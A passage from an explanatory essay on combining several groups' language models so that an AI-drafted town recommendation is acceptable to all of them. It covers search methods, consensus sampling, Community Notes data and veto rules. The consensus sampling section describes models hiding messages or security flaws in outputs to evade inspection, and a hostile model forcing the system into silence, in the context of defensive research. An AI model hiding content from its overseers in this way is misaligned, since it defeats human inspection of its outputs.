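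A town would need this if it built its stakeholder models on different reference models, for example to make their errors less alike.

### Results on tasks with right answers

Chan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with three small models, using ten drafts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they combined two prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The product here is the equally weighted geometric mean.

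| Task | Better prompt alone | Product | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Producing data in a set format | 86.1 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

Combining the prompts helped on every task except the multiple-choice questions. The other models' results were more mixed. On school mathematics, Qwen scored 84.8 per cent with its better prompt but 79.1 per cent with the minimum rule. Phi-4's score on the same task rose from 15.4 to 33.1 per cent with the product.

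Sampling closer to the text-level distribution improved accuracy slightly. When Phi-4 sorted words, moving from token-level combination to sequential Monte Carlo raised accuracy from 26.2 to 28.5 per cent for the product and from 26.6 to 29.0 per cent for the minimum rule. Most of these gains seem to come from weighting the drafts, since changing how often the system copied and dropped drafts, or never doing so, changed the minimum rule's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

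These figures measure accuracy, not agreement on values, and they may overstate how well the method would work for groups in conflict. Combining prompts improved accuracy most on questions that each prompt alone sometimes answered correctly, and improved it little on questions that one prompt usually got right and the other usually got wrong. Groups A and B, whose favourite answers exclude each other, look more like the second case. Chan and colleagues didn't test open-ended writing, which the town needs.

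### Searching for the best worst case

Blair and Larson designed their method for disagreements between people. They treat writing as a token-level decision process, in which the current state is the text so far and each action adds a token. Every person has a stakeholder model, and each token earns that person a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability their model gives it. A person's rewards for a whole text therefore add up to the text's log-probability under their model. The aim is to find the text whose lowest total is highest, which is the minimum rule applied to search. (They also describe a fair lottery over texts.)

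In the paper's illustration, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear power. Both people's models give the opening "We should invest in clean energy" a score of .7. Adding "with a diverse portfolio" gives the whole statement scores of .56 from the solar supporter's model and .63 from the nuclear supporter's, while adding "prioritizing solar" gives .49 and .14. The statement "Go nuclear" scores .20 and .60. The diverse portfolio statement is selected because its lower score, .56, is higher than the lower score of either alternative.

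Real texts have too many branches to check them all, so Blair and Larson use two approximate searches. In both, a reference model given everyone's opinions proposes a few likely tokens at each step.

**Lookahead search** examines possible continuations a few tokens long and scores each one by how satisfied the least satisfied person would be with it. It adds only the first token of the best continuation, then searches again.

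**Beam search** keeps a fixed number of drafts. It extends each one with the proposed tokens, ranks the results by the score each gets from its least satisfied person, and keeps the highest-ranked. Unlike sequential Monte Carlo, it never samples at random.

Blair and Larson expect lookahead to reduce hedging. A search that considers only the next token may keep choosing uninformative words because every substantive word displeases somebody. Looking further ahead can reveal that a contentious opening leads to a well-qualified statement that everyone's model rates highly.

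The high-street example shows why it matters how far ahead the search looks. A search that considers one token at a time chooses "The", because even group C's model gives that opening a probability of .40. If each word is one token, a search that looks four tokens ahead reaches "close" and "leave", where the lowest probability from any group's model falls to .01, so it avoids starting with "The". If the opening were "The town council should", those words would come fifth and the same search would miss the problem.

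The search also depends on which tokens the reference model proposes. If the model has the probabilities used earlier and proposes only two tokens at each step, it proposes "The" and "All", and the search settles on the vague answer without considering the trial. A reference model that has seen the groups' opinions should be more likely to propose a compromise.

### Blair and Larson's results

Blair and Larson compared the searches on three questions from the data of the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements and revises them after criticism. The questions were whether this is a golden age of democracy, whether Britain's ties to Europe should be stronger or weaker, and whether it is acceptable to use animals for food. Each question had written opinions from four or five people. Each stakeholder model was Llama 3.1 8B prompted with one person's opinion.

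Each statement's score is its perplexity, which is *e* raised to minus the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model gave the tokens a typical probability of one in four, and lower is better. The figures below are for the person whose model gave the highest perplexity, averaged over the three questions and three runs.

| Method | Worst-case perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search, four drafts | 2.87 |
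| Lookahead search, four tokens | 4.18 |
| Best of four samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, imitated by prompting Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The searches score much better, but they were designed to minimise the quantity that the table reports. No people rated the statements. The original Habermas Machine was also at a disadvantage because a different model, Chinchilla 70B, wrote its statements, and its style may be less predictable to Llama whatever the content. A single run with 41 residents of Warren County, Kentucky, gave a similar ranking, but this ranking was also based only on perplexity.

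The statements give a reason to doubt perplexity as a measure, because a statement can evidently consist of predictable words and still contradict the people it is meant to represent. Participants took opposite sides only on the question about democracy. All five participants in the discussion of Europe favoured good or closer relations, and all four in the discussion of food thought eating animals was acceptable. In the first run, whose statements Blair and Larson print, beam search produced a statement on democracy that begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", although two of the five participants had written that we are. The best of four samples acknowledged both the progress and the failings of democracy, but that method had an average perplexity of 8.57 on this question, against 3.22 for beam search.

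In further tests, the searches lost much of their advantage. Blair and Larson used five new questions and had a different small model, Gemma 2 9B, write the statements. They calculated perplexity with both Gemma and Llama, and had GPT-4.1 rank the six methods' statements from each person's point of view. The last column averages the worst rank from any person's point of view, where 1 is best and 6 is worst.

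| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 samples | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 samples | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search, four drafts | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead search, three tokens | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search nearly matched the best of 50 samples when Gemma did the scoring, but it fell well behind when Llama did. This suggests that the search was partly exploiting quirks in Gemma's scoring. Keeping eight drafts instead of four didn't help, and raised the perplexity under Gemma from 7.84 to 12.56. Blair and Larson suspect that the search discards drafts too early, based on unfinished text.

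The success of simple sampling is encouraging for unanimous acceptance, because this method works just as well with approval scores and thresholds as with word probabilities. Word-by-word search makes most sense when the reference model would hardly ever write an acceptable text on its own.

The stakeholder models need to check the final version of the text, whichever method generates it. Both of Blair and Larson's searches finish by prompting a model to repair the ending by removing repetition and completing or deleting unfinished sentences, but the stakeholder models don't check the edited text. Blair and Larson advise treating the results as contributions to a discussion, not as binding decisions.

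### Switching between models

Other systems that use several models to generate text have a different aim. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), for example, switches between models from token to token to serve a single target score. Each model proposes several next tokens, and the system estimates how well each token would serve that score in the long run, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. It adds the best token, and all the models continue from there.

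Collab is meant to combine the skills of different models, such as a general chat model and a chemistry specialist. GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those of the alternatives in 50 to 74 per cent of comparisons.

The method accepts each token if at least one model supports it, so the finished text may be one that no model would have written. In one example, both models answered −10 when asked for 10 + 10 + 10 − 30, while the switching system correctly answered 0. This is an advantage in arithmetic, but in the high street case it could produce a text that no group accepts. The method also needs a single target score, which conflicting groups don't have.

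### Computing costs

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many drafts the stakeholder models must evaluate for each new token. With three stakeholder models, the token-level product needs 3 evaluations per token. Beam search with four drafts needs 12, and sequential Monte Carlo with ten drafts needs 30. A four-token lookahead with two proposals at each step needs 45, because each model evaluates 15 partial texts. Storing earlier calculations reduces these numbers, since many drafts share their opening words. Lew and colleagues say that sequential Monte Carlo then needs close to the same computation as beam search.

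When complete texts are sampled, the reference model generates all 50 drafts and the stakeholder models only score them. Scoring is much faster than generating because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

Chan and colleagues timed their methods on the task of producing data in a set format, with two prompts or two models and ordinary graphics cards:

| Method | Seconds per output |
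|---|---|
| One model | about .3 |
| Token-level product | about 2 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 drafts | 4.6 to 4.9 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 drafts | 20 to 26 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 drafts, byte by byte | 76 to 155 |

A wait of two and a half minutes is acceptable for a town that wants one answer about its high street, but too long for someone chatting with an assistant. Building every stakeholder model on the same reference model avoids the byte-by-byte procedure and makes the system many times faster, but the models then share more of their errors.

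## When no output is acceptable to everyone

In the high-street example, a threshold of .15 rejected all four answers. A system that requires everyone's acceptance must then either output nothing or relax that requirement. How often this happens depends on how much the stakeholder models agree.

### Measuring overlap

The overlap measures that agreement by adding up the lowest probability that any model gives each output. It is 1 when the models are identical and 0 when every output gets zero probability from at least one of them. The high street's overlap of .26 comes almost entirely from the weekend trial and the vague answer. Adding a group can lower the overlap but never raise it. Groups B and C alone would have an overlap of .66, and adding A lowers it to .26. A and B alone already have an overlap of .26, and adding C leaves it unchanged because C's model never gives the lowest probability.

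### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a procedure that answers when models agree enough and otherwise abstains. It works with any models that can write texts and calculate the probability of a given text:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a complete draft.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to this draft.
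3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all of them, and accept the draft with the resulting probability.
4. If the draft fails, return to step 1. After *R* failed drafts, abstain.

The designer chooses *s* and *R*. With *s* = 1, only the lowest probability counts in the top half of the fraction. The high-street answers then have these chances in each round:

| Answer | Drafted | Accepted once drafted | Drafted and accepted |
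|---|---|---|---|
| P: close the street | .25 | .04 | .01 |
| N: leave it open | .36 | .03 | .01 |
| T: weekend trial with a review | .21 | .67 | .14 |
| V: "all interests should be weighed" | .18 | .55 | .10 |

The last column adds up to .26, so the chance of an answer in each round equals the overlap. The system abstains with probability .74 if *R* is 1, .74⁵ = .22 if *R* is 5, and .74¹⁰ = .05 if *R* is 10. When it does answer, it gives each output the same probability as the minimum rule does.

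Kalai and colleagues' paper is about safety and does not discuss groups with conflicting values. They worry that a model could hide a message in an ordinary picture, or a security flaw in a long program, so that no inspection of the output could find it. Such an output is much more probable under the model that produced it than under the others, so comparing the probabilities can expose it.

The same mathematics can give each group something close to a veto. Let *U* be any set of outputs, such as all the texts that group A would find intolerable. With *s* = 1, Kalai and colleagues' main theorem becomes

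probability that the system produces something in *U* ≤ *R* × the lowest probability that any model gives to *U*

If A's model produces texts that A finds intolerable 1 per cent of the time, the system produces them at most 1 per cent of the time with one round and at most 10 per cent with ten rounds. Nobody has to list these texts in advance. But this limit protects A only if A's model rarely produces what A would reject, which is uncertain if the model was trained on posts that also quote A's opponents.

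Another of their results helps explain the bound. The system behaves exactly as if A's model wrote all *R* drafts and the other models could only select which of them, if any, to release. The same is true for B and C. A larger *R* gives the other models more drafts to select from, which weakens each group's protection but makes silence less likely. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on this trade-off.

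### Forcing the system into silence

Kalai and colleagues note that with *s* = 1, one hostile model can make the system abstain every time. It only has to put all its probability on a text that no other model would generate, which reduces the overlap to zero.

An overconfident model can have much the same effect by accident. Suppose A's model gave closing the street a probability of .97 and each of the other answers .01. The overlap would fall from .26 to .04, and the chance of abstaining after ten rounds would rise from .05 to .66. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found such overconfidence in prompted models, so a town should expect overconfidence to cause some of its system's abstentions.

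A higher *s* protects against this. If two of three models are sound and overlap by at least .2, with *s* = 2 the system abstains with probability at most .9 to the power *R*, whatever the third model does. Kalai and colleagues tested this setting on 30 prompts for pictures, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one, and it abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly.

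Protection against a hostile model also removes the veto of groups with conflicting values. If the other models can override a hostile model, they can also override the model of a group with a serious objection, because the procedure uses only the models' probabilities and cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Where the method comes from

Consensus sampling extends a method for stopping models from reproducing copyrighted works, introduced in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023). The method splits the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half, then trains a model on each half. If one model has memorised a poem, it gives the poem a high probability, while the other model gives it almost none. The minimum rule therefore nearly eliminates the poem but keeps what both models learned.

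In the copyright example, each model reproduces its own memorised text half the time and otherwise draws from a shared set of texts. The combined model draws only from the shared set. This works well for copyright because nobody wanted the memorised texts, but in the town example the method removes the groups' favourite answers.

Vyas and colleagues also show that if the two models are nearly identical, the combined model is nearly identical to both, so it loses little quality. When groups are in conflict, their stakeholder models are far apart, so this result gives the town very little assurance about the quality of its combined model.

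*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser et al., 2024) presents a later method that avoids abstaining by adjusting the models' weights as the text grows. It gives less weight to whichever model has dominated so far, so that the text stays about equally probable under both. This reduced copying by a factor of more than 25 in the paper's tests. But a text can be equally probable under two models because it is very improbable under both. Balancing the models of groups A and B would therefore stop either from dominating, but the text could still be unacceptable to one or both groups.

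### Why long texts are hard

Small differences between models can add up over a long text. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, Σ √(*p*₁(*y*) × *p*₂(*y*)), measures the similarity of two models and equals 1 if they are identical. It is never smaller than the overlap, because the lower of two probabilities is never greater than the square root of their product. If each token is independent of the others, the coefficient for a whole text is the product of the coefficients for its tokens.

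Suppose the coefficient is .99 for each token. This is about the similarity of two models choosing between two words, where one gives them probabilities of .57 and .43 and the other gives them .43 and .57. The overlap is then at most .99²⁰⁰ = .13 for a 200-token text and .99¹⁰⁰⁰ = .00004 for a 1,000-token text. With *s* = 1 and ten rounds, the system would abstain at least 24 per cent of the time on the shorter text and more than 99.9 per cent of the time on the longer one. More rounds would make it abstain less often, but only by giving up the protection. To answer regularly at 1,000 tokens, the system would need tens of thousands of rounds, and the bound would then allow an output to be tens of thousands of times as probable as it is in some group's model.

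Kalai and colleagues think the method may still work because real tokens are not independent. A good language model adapts to the text so far. If the opening uses British spelling, every model will probably continue with it, even those that would rarely have chosen it, so the difference in spelling reduces the overlap once instead of at every word. But Kalai and colleagues also report that earlier experiments by Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. Neither paper measured the overlap between models of groups with different values, so nobody knows how quickly it would shrink for a town's answers.

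Short, constrained answers are safer. Kalai and colleagues point out that for a yes-or-no decision, overlap measures how far the models agree on the decision, and differences in style don't reduce it.

### A version that always answers

Reliable Consensus Sampling, a December 2025 variant described in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, never abstains. The system keeps its failed drafts, and after *R* failures it shortlists those that came closest to acceptance and returns one of them.

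Returning a draft even when all *R* drafts fail adds a term to the bound on unsafe outputs, equal to the probability that all *R* fail multiplied by the probability that the draft then returned is unsafe. This term is tiny if the models overlap a lot but large if they hardly overlap, which is when a system would otherwise abstain. With a single round, the system returns its only draft whether or not it passes, so the method is just the mixture. The safety argument also requires most of the models to be safe.

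In simulations where fewer than half the models were unsafe, the new method returned an output from a safe model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for ordinary consensus sampling. These figures count abstentions as failures. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72 per cent of the time and released an output from an unsafe model, which it was meant to prevent, about 8 per cent of the time. The new method answered far more often, but it also released outputs from unsafe models roughly twice as often, in about 17 per cent of cases.

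### Whether silence is neutral

Kalai and colleagues count every abstention as safe. That is reasonable for hidden messages, since a picture that nobody receives can't leak a credit card number. In the town, however, cars can already use the high street, so if the system abstains they will go on using it, which is the outcome Group B wanted.

The bound limits what the system recommends, but not what the town ends up with. With one round, the system recommends leaving the street open only 1 per cent of the time, as the bound requires, but it abstains 74 per cent of the time. If the council changes nothing without a recommendation, the street stays open in at least 75 per cent of cases, even though A's model gives that answer a probability of .01.

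A defender can reply that an adviser who stays silent hasn't decided anything. The residents can still hold a vote or lobby the council, and they may prefer that to a contested recommendation made in everyone's name. This is a good reply where such a procedure exists and people use it, but it fails where the system has replaced the procedure or where delay settles the matter. For example, if the question is whether to close the street for a festival next Saturday, the street stays open unless someone decides in time.

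The town could choose a different default, such as a public vote whenever the system abstains. No default is neutral, and a vote would favour B and C. But residents could agree on a default before they know which questions will come up, which is when Buchanan and Tullock thought unanimous consent was most realistic. The town would then at least have chosen who benefits when the system abstains, rather than leaving that to the existing arrangement.

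Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude can always satisfy its hard constraints, a short list of things it must never do, by refusing, because the constraints only forbid actions and refusing takes none of them. It also says that refusing has downsides and is not automatically the right choice. A requirement of unanimous acceptance likewise only forbids outputs, so a system that never answered would satisfy it. The town therefore also has to judge its system by other measures, including how often it answers and who loses out when it doesn't.

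### Evidence from Community Notes

The social network X's Community Notes programme is a large experiment in publishing only what opposing sides accept. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful.

The algorithm predicts each rating as μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ. Here μ is the general tendency to give good ratings, and *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is high when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness beyond what shared viewpoints explain, and X displays a note only if its *i*ₙ is high. This requires less than unanimous acceptance, because X can display a note that some raters reject. Notes also mostly concern facts, which people should agree on more easily than values.

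Even so, most notes never appear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes up to July 2024. X displayed 10.0 per cent of them, but 30.2 per cent of those later lost their status and disappeared, leaving about 7 per cent. From September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 8.9 per cent of notes written by people and 18.0 per cent of notes written by AI accounts, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Meta has adopted the same idea, and Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that its 1.4 million American contributors have published about 0.036 notes each.

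Many false posts therefore go uncorrected. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1 per cent of the false election claims it had identified on X (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). On Instagram, notes covered 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked (Mantzarlis, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026).

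Disagreement is only part of the reason. R Street Institute argues that most notes never get enough ratings. Among notes that receive a verdict, it finds that 68.5 per cent of human notes and 88.8 per cent of AI notes succeed. These percentages make agreement look easier than it is, because they cover only notes on which raters agreed, for or against. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a note on which raters cannot agree keeps the same "Needs More Ratings" label as one that few people have rated, so these figures do not directly show the effect of disagreement.

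Agreement also takes time. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that notes rated helpful take a median of 6.2 hours to reach that status, and an average of 21.7. For health claims, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for a note and another 7.2 for a verdict. In a sample of false claims widely shared during two hurricanes in 2024, ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found visible notes on only 10 per cent, after an average of 46 hours.

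The delay greatly reduces a note's effect. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a displayed note reduces later reposts by 46.1 per cent, but reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6 per cent, because most of the spread happens before the note appears. Researchers at the University of Rochester found that people were 32 per cent more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose notes only contributors could see. Being corrected does not seem to change how people post afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) found no overall change over four weeks, though the quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts went on to post 10.2 per cent more.

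Showing no note also favours one side, because a false post keeps spreading, to the benefit of its author. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found that notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health, from posts by influential users, and from posts by left-leaning authors. After X displayed a note, raters with views opposed to the note writer's turned against it, which seems to have caused many of the disappearances. Nudo and colleagues found that whether a note appears often depends on a few dozen very active raters, who are more polarised than the rest. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and suggests that writers may leave if their notes never appear.

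Stakeholder models can rate every draft within seconds, so the town would not go without an answer because raters were scarce or slow. The models would not resolve the disagreement itself, however, and the delays would return if the town asked real residents to confirm what their models had accepted.

### What a system can do instead of abstaining

One option is to lower the bar for acceptance. With *s* = 2, consensus sampling averages the two lowest probabilities. In the high-street example, this reduces the chance of abstaining after five rounds from .22 to .03, but it does so by overruling group A. The most probable answer becomes N, at .37, ahead of the trial at .33.

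Requiring fewer models to agree does much less harm when they are all meant to find the same right answer. In Liu's experiments, a panel of four models answered 53 per cent of olympiad mathematics problems when all four had to agree, and 72 per cent when three were enough. Accuracy fell only from 92.5 to 88.8 per cent. The extra mistakes affect whoever happens to ask a hard question, whereas in the town they would affect the same group whenever it disagreed with the other two. A lower threshold is therefore easier to defend for urgent or factual questions, and the town should set it before anyone knows which group it will overrule.

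**Asking for something shorter or more abstract** groups outputs together, which can never lower the overlap and helps a lot when the models say the same thing in different words. If A's and B's models always worded the weekend trial differently, the overlap would be .12, and treating the two wordings as one answer would restore it to .26. Grouping does not resolve a real conflict. If the question is only whether there should be some kind of closure, with P and T counted as yes and N and V as no, the overlap is still .26.

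Cutting an answer down to the parts everyone accepts has a different risk, since people may accept those parts only as part of a package. Group B might accept a weekend trial only because of the review, so a system that dropped the review to shorten the answer would lose B's acceptance. More abstract answers can also win agreement by being vague.

**One model could write while the others check.** Kalai and colleagues suggest that a small, trusted model could write the text, with larger models supplying hints and acting as gatekeepers. In a town, the reference model could write and the stakeholder models could check, which would remove most differences of style. A suitable rule, from Vyas and colleagues, is to accept a draft only if the writer's probability for it is at most 2^*k* times every other model's. With the reference model's probabilities from earlier, *k* = 2 lets through only the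 trial. The reference model writes the trial once in twenty drafts, so after ten drafts the system would abstain 60 per cent of the time. With *k* = 3 it would almost never abstain, but nine out of ten of its answers would be the vague one.

One option is to list the views that people hold. A group that could never accept "close the street" as a recommendation may accept "group A wants to close the street, for these reasons" as a description. A useful list would also include the options each group could accept and the objection that blocked each proposal, so that residents could continue the discussion from there. The models should still check that the list describes their groups fairly. Lists work badly for questions of fact, where they can present a false claim as equal to a true one. They also leave the decision about the street to somebody else.

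**Giving each group its own answer** works for private matters, such as what to cook, where one person's answer imposes nothing on others. It cannot settle the high street question, because three groups would receive three recommendations for a single street, and each might never hear the others' objections. A better use is to give every group the same proposal with different reasons, as Gaus's theory allows. The system could tell A that the trial would make the street quieter at weekends and tell B that the trial ends with a review, provided that both statements are true and each group can read what the system told the other.

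## How much power a veto gives to minorities

If every group's model must accept an output, any group can veto it, whatever the others think. Some vetoes are much easier to defend than others.

### Protection and extraction

Group B can use its veto to protect its members from serious harm by stopping the town from closing the high street altogether. It can also withhold a benefit that group A badly wants by blocking the weekend trial, even though the trial would do B little harm. Or it can demand that the town build it a free car park in exchange for agreeing to the trial.

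Suppose the trial is worth £100 to each of 7,000 residents and would cost each of 100 market traders £50. A payment of £5,000 would fully protect the traders from loss, and anything they received beyond that would be extraction. But traders with a veto could hold out for almost all of the £700,000 that the residents stand to gain.

The best argument for a strong veto is that it helps minorities that lose every vote, since a majority has little reason to look for a compromise until somebody can stop it. The best argument against it is that it can just as easily block a reform that would end an injustice. A veto is also most valuable to the people who are happiest with the status quo, because they lose least if talks fail.

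Stakeholder models could limit the concessions a minority extracts with its veto. A model that accurately predicts what the traders could live with would accept the trial with £50 each, if the traders it learned from had answered honestly. The limit also depends on how the models are combined. With a threshold, the system can stop making concessions once every model accepts the text, whereas the minimum rule favours further concessions to the least satisfied group until another group is equally dissatisfied.

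### The liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of Poland–Lithuania, gave each deputy a veto for well over a century. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński objected to extending the session, and the chamber accepted that this ended the session. By custom, a single objection also cancelled every bill the session had already agreed to. In 1688 a veto ended a Sejm before it had begun its business. Under Augustus III, who reigned until 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws. Magnates and neighbouring powers paid deputies to object. Reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of May 1791, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country by 1795.

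The veto had serious defenders, since it protected provinces and minor nobles from the king and his allies. In earlier decades, the norm of unanimity had also worked tolerably well because deputies persuaded objectors to agree. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, advising the Poles in the early 1770s, wanted to keep the veto only for fundamental laws. He also proposed that a special court later judge anyone who used it alone, and either sentence him to death or honour him for life.

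Historians disagree about how far the veto caused the country's decline and how far it served people who would have found another means. The Sejm's rule was also harsher than anything the town is considering. If each of the Sejm's roughly 170 deputies had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, there would be an 82 per cent chance of at least one objection, compared with 3 per cent for three groups. One objection also cancelled a whole session's work, so a deputy who disliked one tax could threaten every other law. A town can avoid that by applying the veto to one output at a time, but adding models would still make an objection more likely.

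### Who counts as a group

A group's power also depends on how the developers draw group boundaries. In the product of experts, splitting group B into two identical groups raises the probability of N (leaving the street open) from .16 to .50, and splitting it into three raises the probability to .83. If group A also splits in two while B is counted twice, the trial's probability rises to .71, and C, which didn't split, loses influence.

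Adding copies of a model doesn't change the minimum rule's result, but merging groups can. Suppose the developers put A and B, in equal numbers, into a single group of "long-standing residents" and give it a model that averages theirs. The merged model gives N a probability of about .36, and so does C's model. After rescaling, the minimum rule gives N a probability of .52, up from .04, although no resident has changed their mind. Group A has lost its veto because the developers combined it with its opponents.

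Weighting each model by its group's population solves the problem of copies. Suppose the town has 2,200 people in A, 4,800 in B and 3,000 in C, so the weights in the geometric mean are .22, .48 and .30. If B is split in half, each half gets a weight of .24 and the result stays the same. But A's protection shrinks with its weight. A's probability of .01 for N cut the unweighted product to a hundredth, but it multiplies the weighted one by .01 to the power .22, or .36. N becomes the most probable answer, at .36, ahead of the trial at .30.

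If every group has equal weight, a side gains influence by getting itself counted more often. Weighting people equally instead weakens small groups, which most need a veto. A town that uses the minimum rule has to decide how large a group must be to get a model.

### Polis and Collective Constitutional AI

Polis, an online platform for large public discussions, groups participants by their votes. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides the map into clusters. There is no one "right way" to do this, according to *Opinion Group*, a guide from The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis.

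Polis then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so a small group counts as much as a large one. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the score as a way to counter the "tyranny of the majority". To estimate a group's rate, the software can add 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, so that the rate is one half before anyone votes. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 80 per cent of each group supports scores .64 with two groups and .33 with five. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the minimum rule, scoring each statement by its lowest rate of approval in any group.

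*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) used this score to choose principles for training a language model. In 2023 the researchers asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275, and Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution for Claude at the time. This set the cut-off at a score of .723.

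Neither group's rate can exceed 1, so a statement could qualify only if at least 72.3 per cent of the votes in each group were "agree". Each group therefore had a veto, whatever its size. Above that level, higher support in one group could make up for lower support in the other. A statement with 97 and 75 per cent support would qualify, while one with 84 per cent in both groups would fail. A "pass" vote lowered a statement's score as much as a "disagree", although someone who passes may well find the rule acceptable.

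Anthropic's account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives examples of statements the groups blocked. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution includes neither. The finished document, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), has 75 principles.

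The model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. But both models answered political survey questions slightly more like liberals than like conservatives. The groups could veto the principles but not the outputs of the model trained on them. To reduce off-topic answers, the researchers screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, so those people had no say in either.

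### The proportional veto core

A veto need not be all or nothing. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving each coalition the power to block a share of the options that matches its share of the people. A coalition of 30 per cent can block an option if all its members prefer the same set of more than 70 per cent of the options to it. In general, a coalition *S* blocks option *c* if

(share of people in *S*) + (share of options that everyone in *S* prefers to *c*) > 1

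The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition can block. Any set of people can form a coalition, so the developers don't have to define the groups. Splitting B in two changes nothing, because its 4,800 members can still act together. Bribing one deputy would also achieve less, because in a Sejm of 170 that deputy could have blocked only the worst 1/170 of the options.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) describes an older procedure for individuals that Moulin built on. Each voter proposes an option, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking out one option each until one is left. The result can depend on who goes first, while Moulin's core treats all voters alike. He proved that the core always contains at least one option, and that giving coalitions any more power could leave it empty. For two voters, the core contains the options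 in the top half of both rankings, except any that both voters rank below some other option.

If the town's three groups were the same size, the core would contain the trial and the vague answer. Group A, with a third of the people, prefers three of the four answers to N, and 1/3 + 3/4 is more than 1, so it could block N. Group B could block P (closing the street) in the same way. With the real populations, Group A has only 22 per cent of the people, and .22 + .75 is less than 1, so it can't block N. Groups B and C together have 78 per cent, and both prefer N to everything else. Since .78 + .25 is more than 1, they can block the other three answers, and the core contains only N.

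The core therefore falls between a full veto and majority rule, but it protects a small group only if there are enough options. Group A could block the 21 plans it liked least if there were a hundred different plans for the street, but it can't block any when there are only four.

### When the core contains an option nobody accepts

The core is never empty, so it can't guarantee acceptance. Suppose three equal groups are considering options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Each group detests a different one of the first three, accepts the other two, and finds *d* slightly less bad than the one it detests. Each group can block the option it detests, which leaves only *d*. No group accepts *d*, while each of the other options is acceptable to two of the three groups. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example with the same problem.

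They repair it by asking people which options they accept as well as how they rank them. Under their preferred rule, people can join a coalition against an option only if they don't accept it, and the coalition's strength is its size divided by the number of people who accept the option. If everyone else accepts an option, a coalition of 10 per cent can block the worst 11 per cent of the options, and a coalition of 30 per cent the worst 43 per cent. Half the population can block anything, so an option needs acceptance from at least half the people. In the example above this rule rejects all four options, so the system may again have nothing to offer.

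Dong and colleagues tested their rules on several datasets, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could flag any as unacceptable. In 50 cases, approving every response that half the people accepted let through at least one that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, a version of Moulin's core in which people can block only what they don't accept let through a response that fewer than half the people accepted. Neither error occurred under the combined rule, as its design guarantees.

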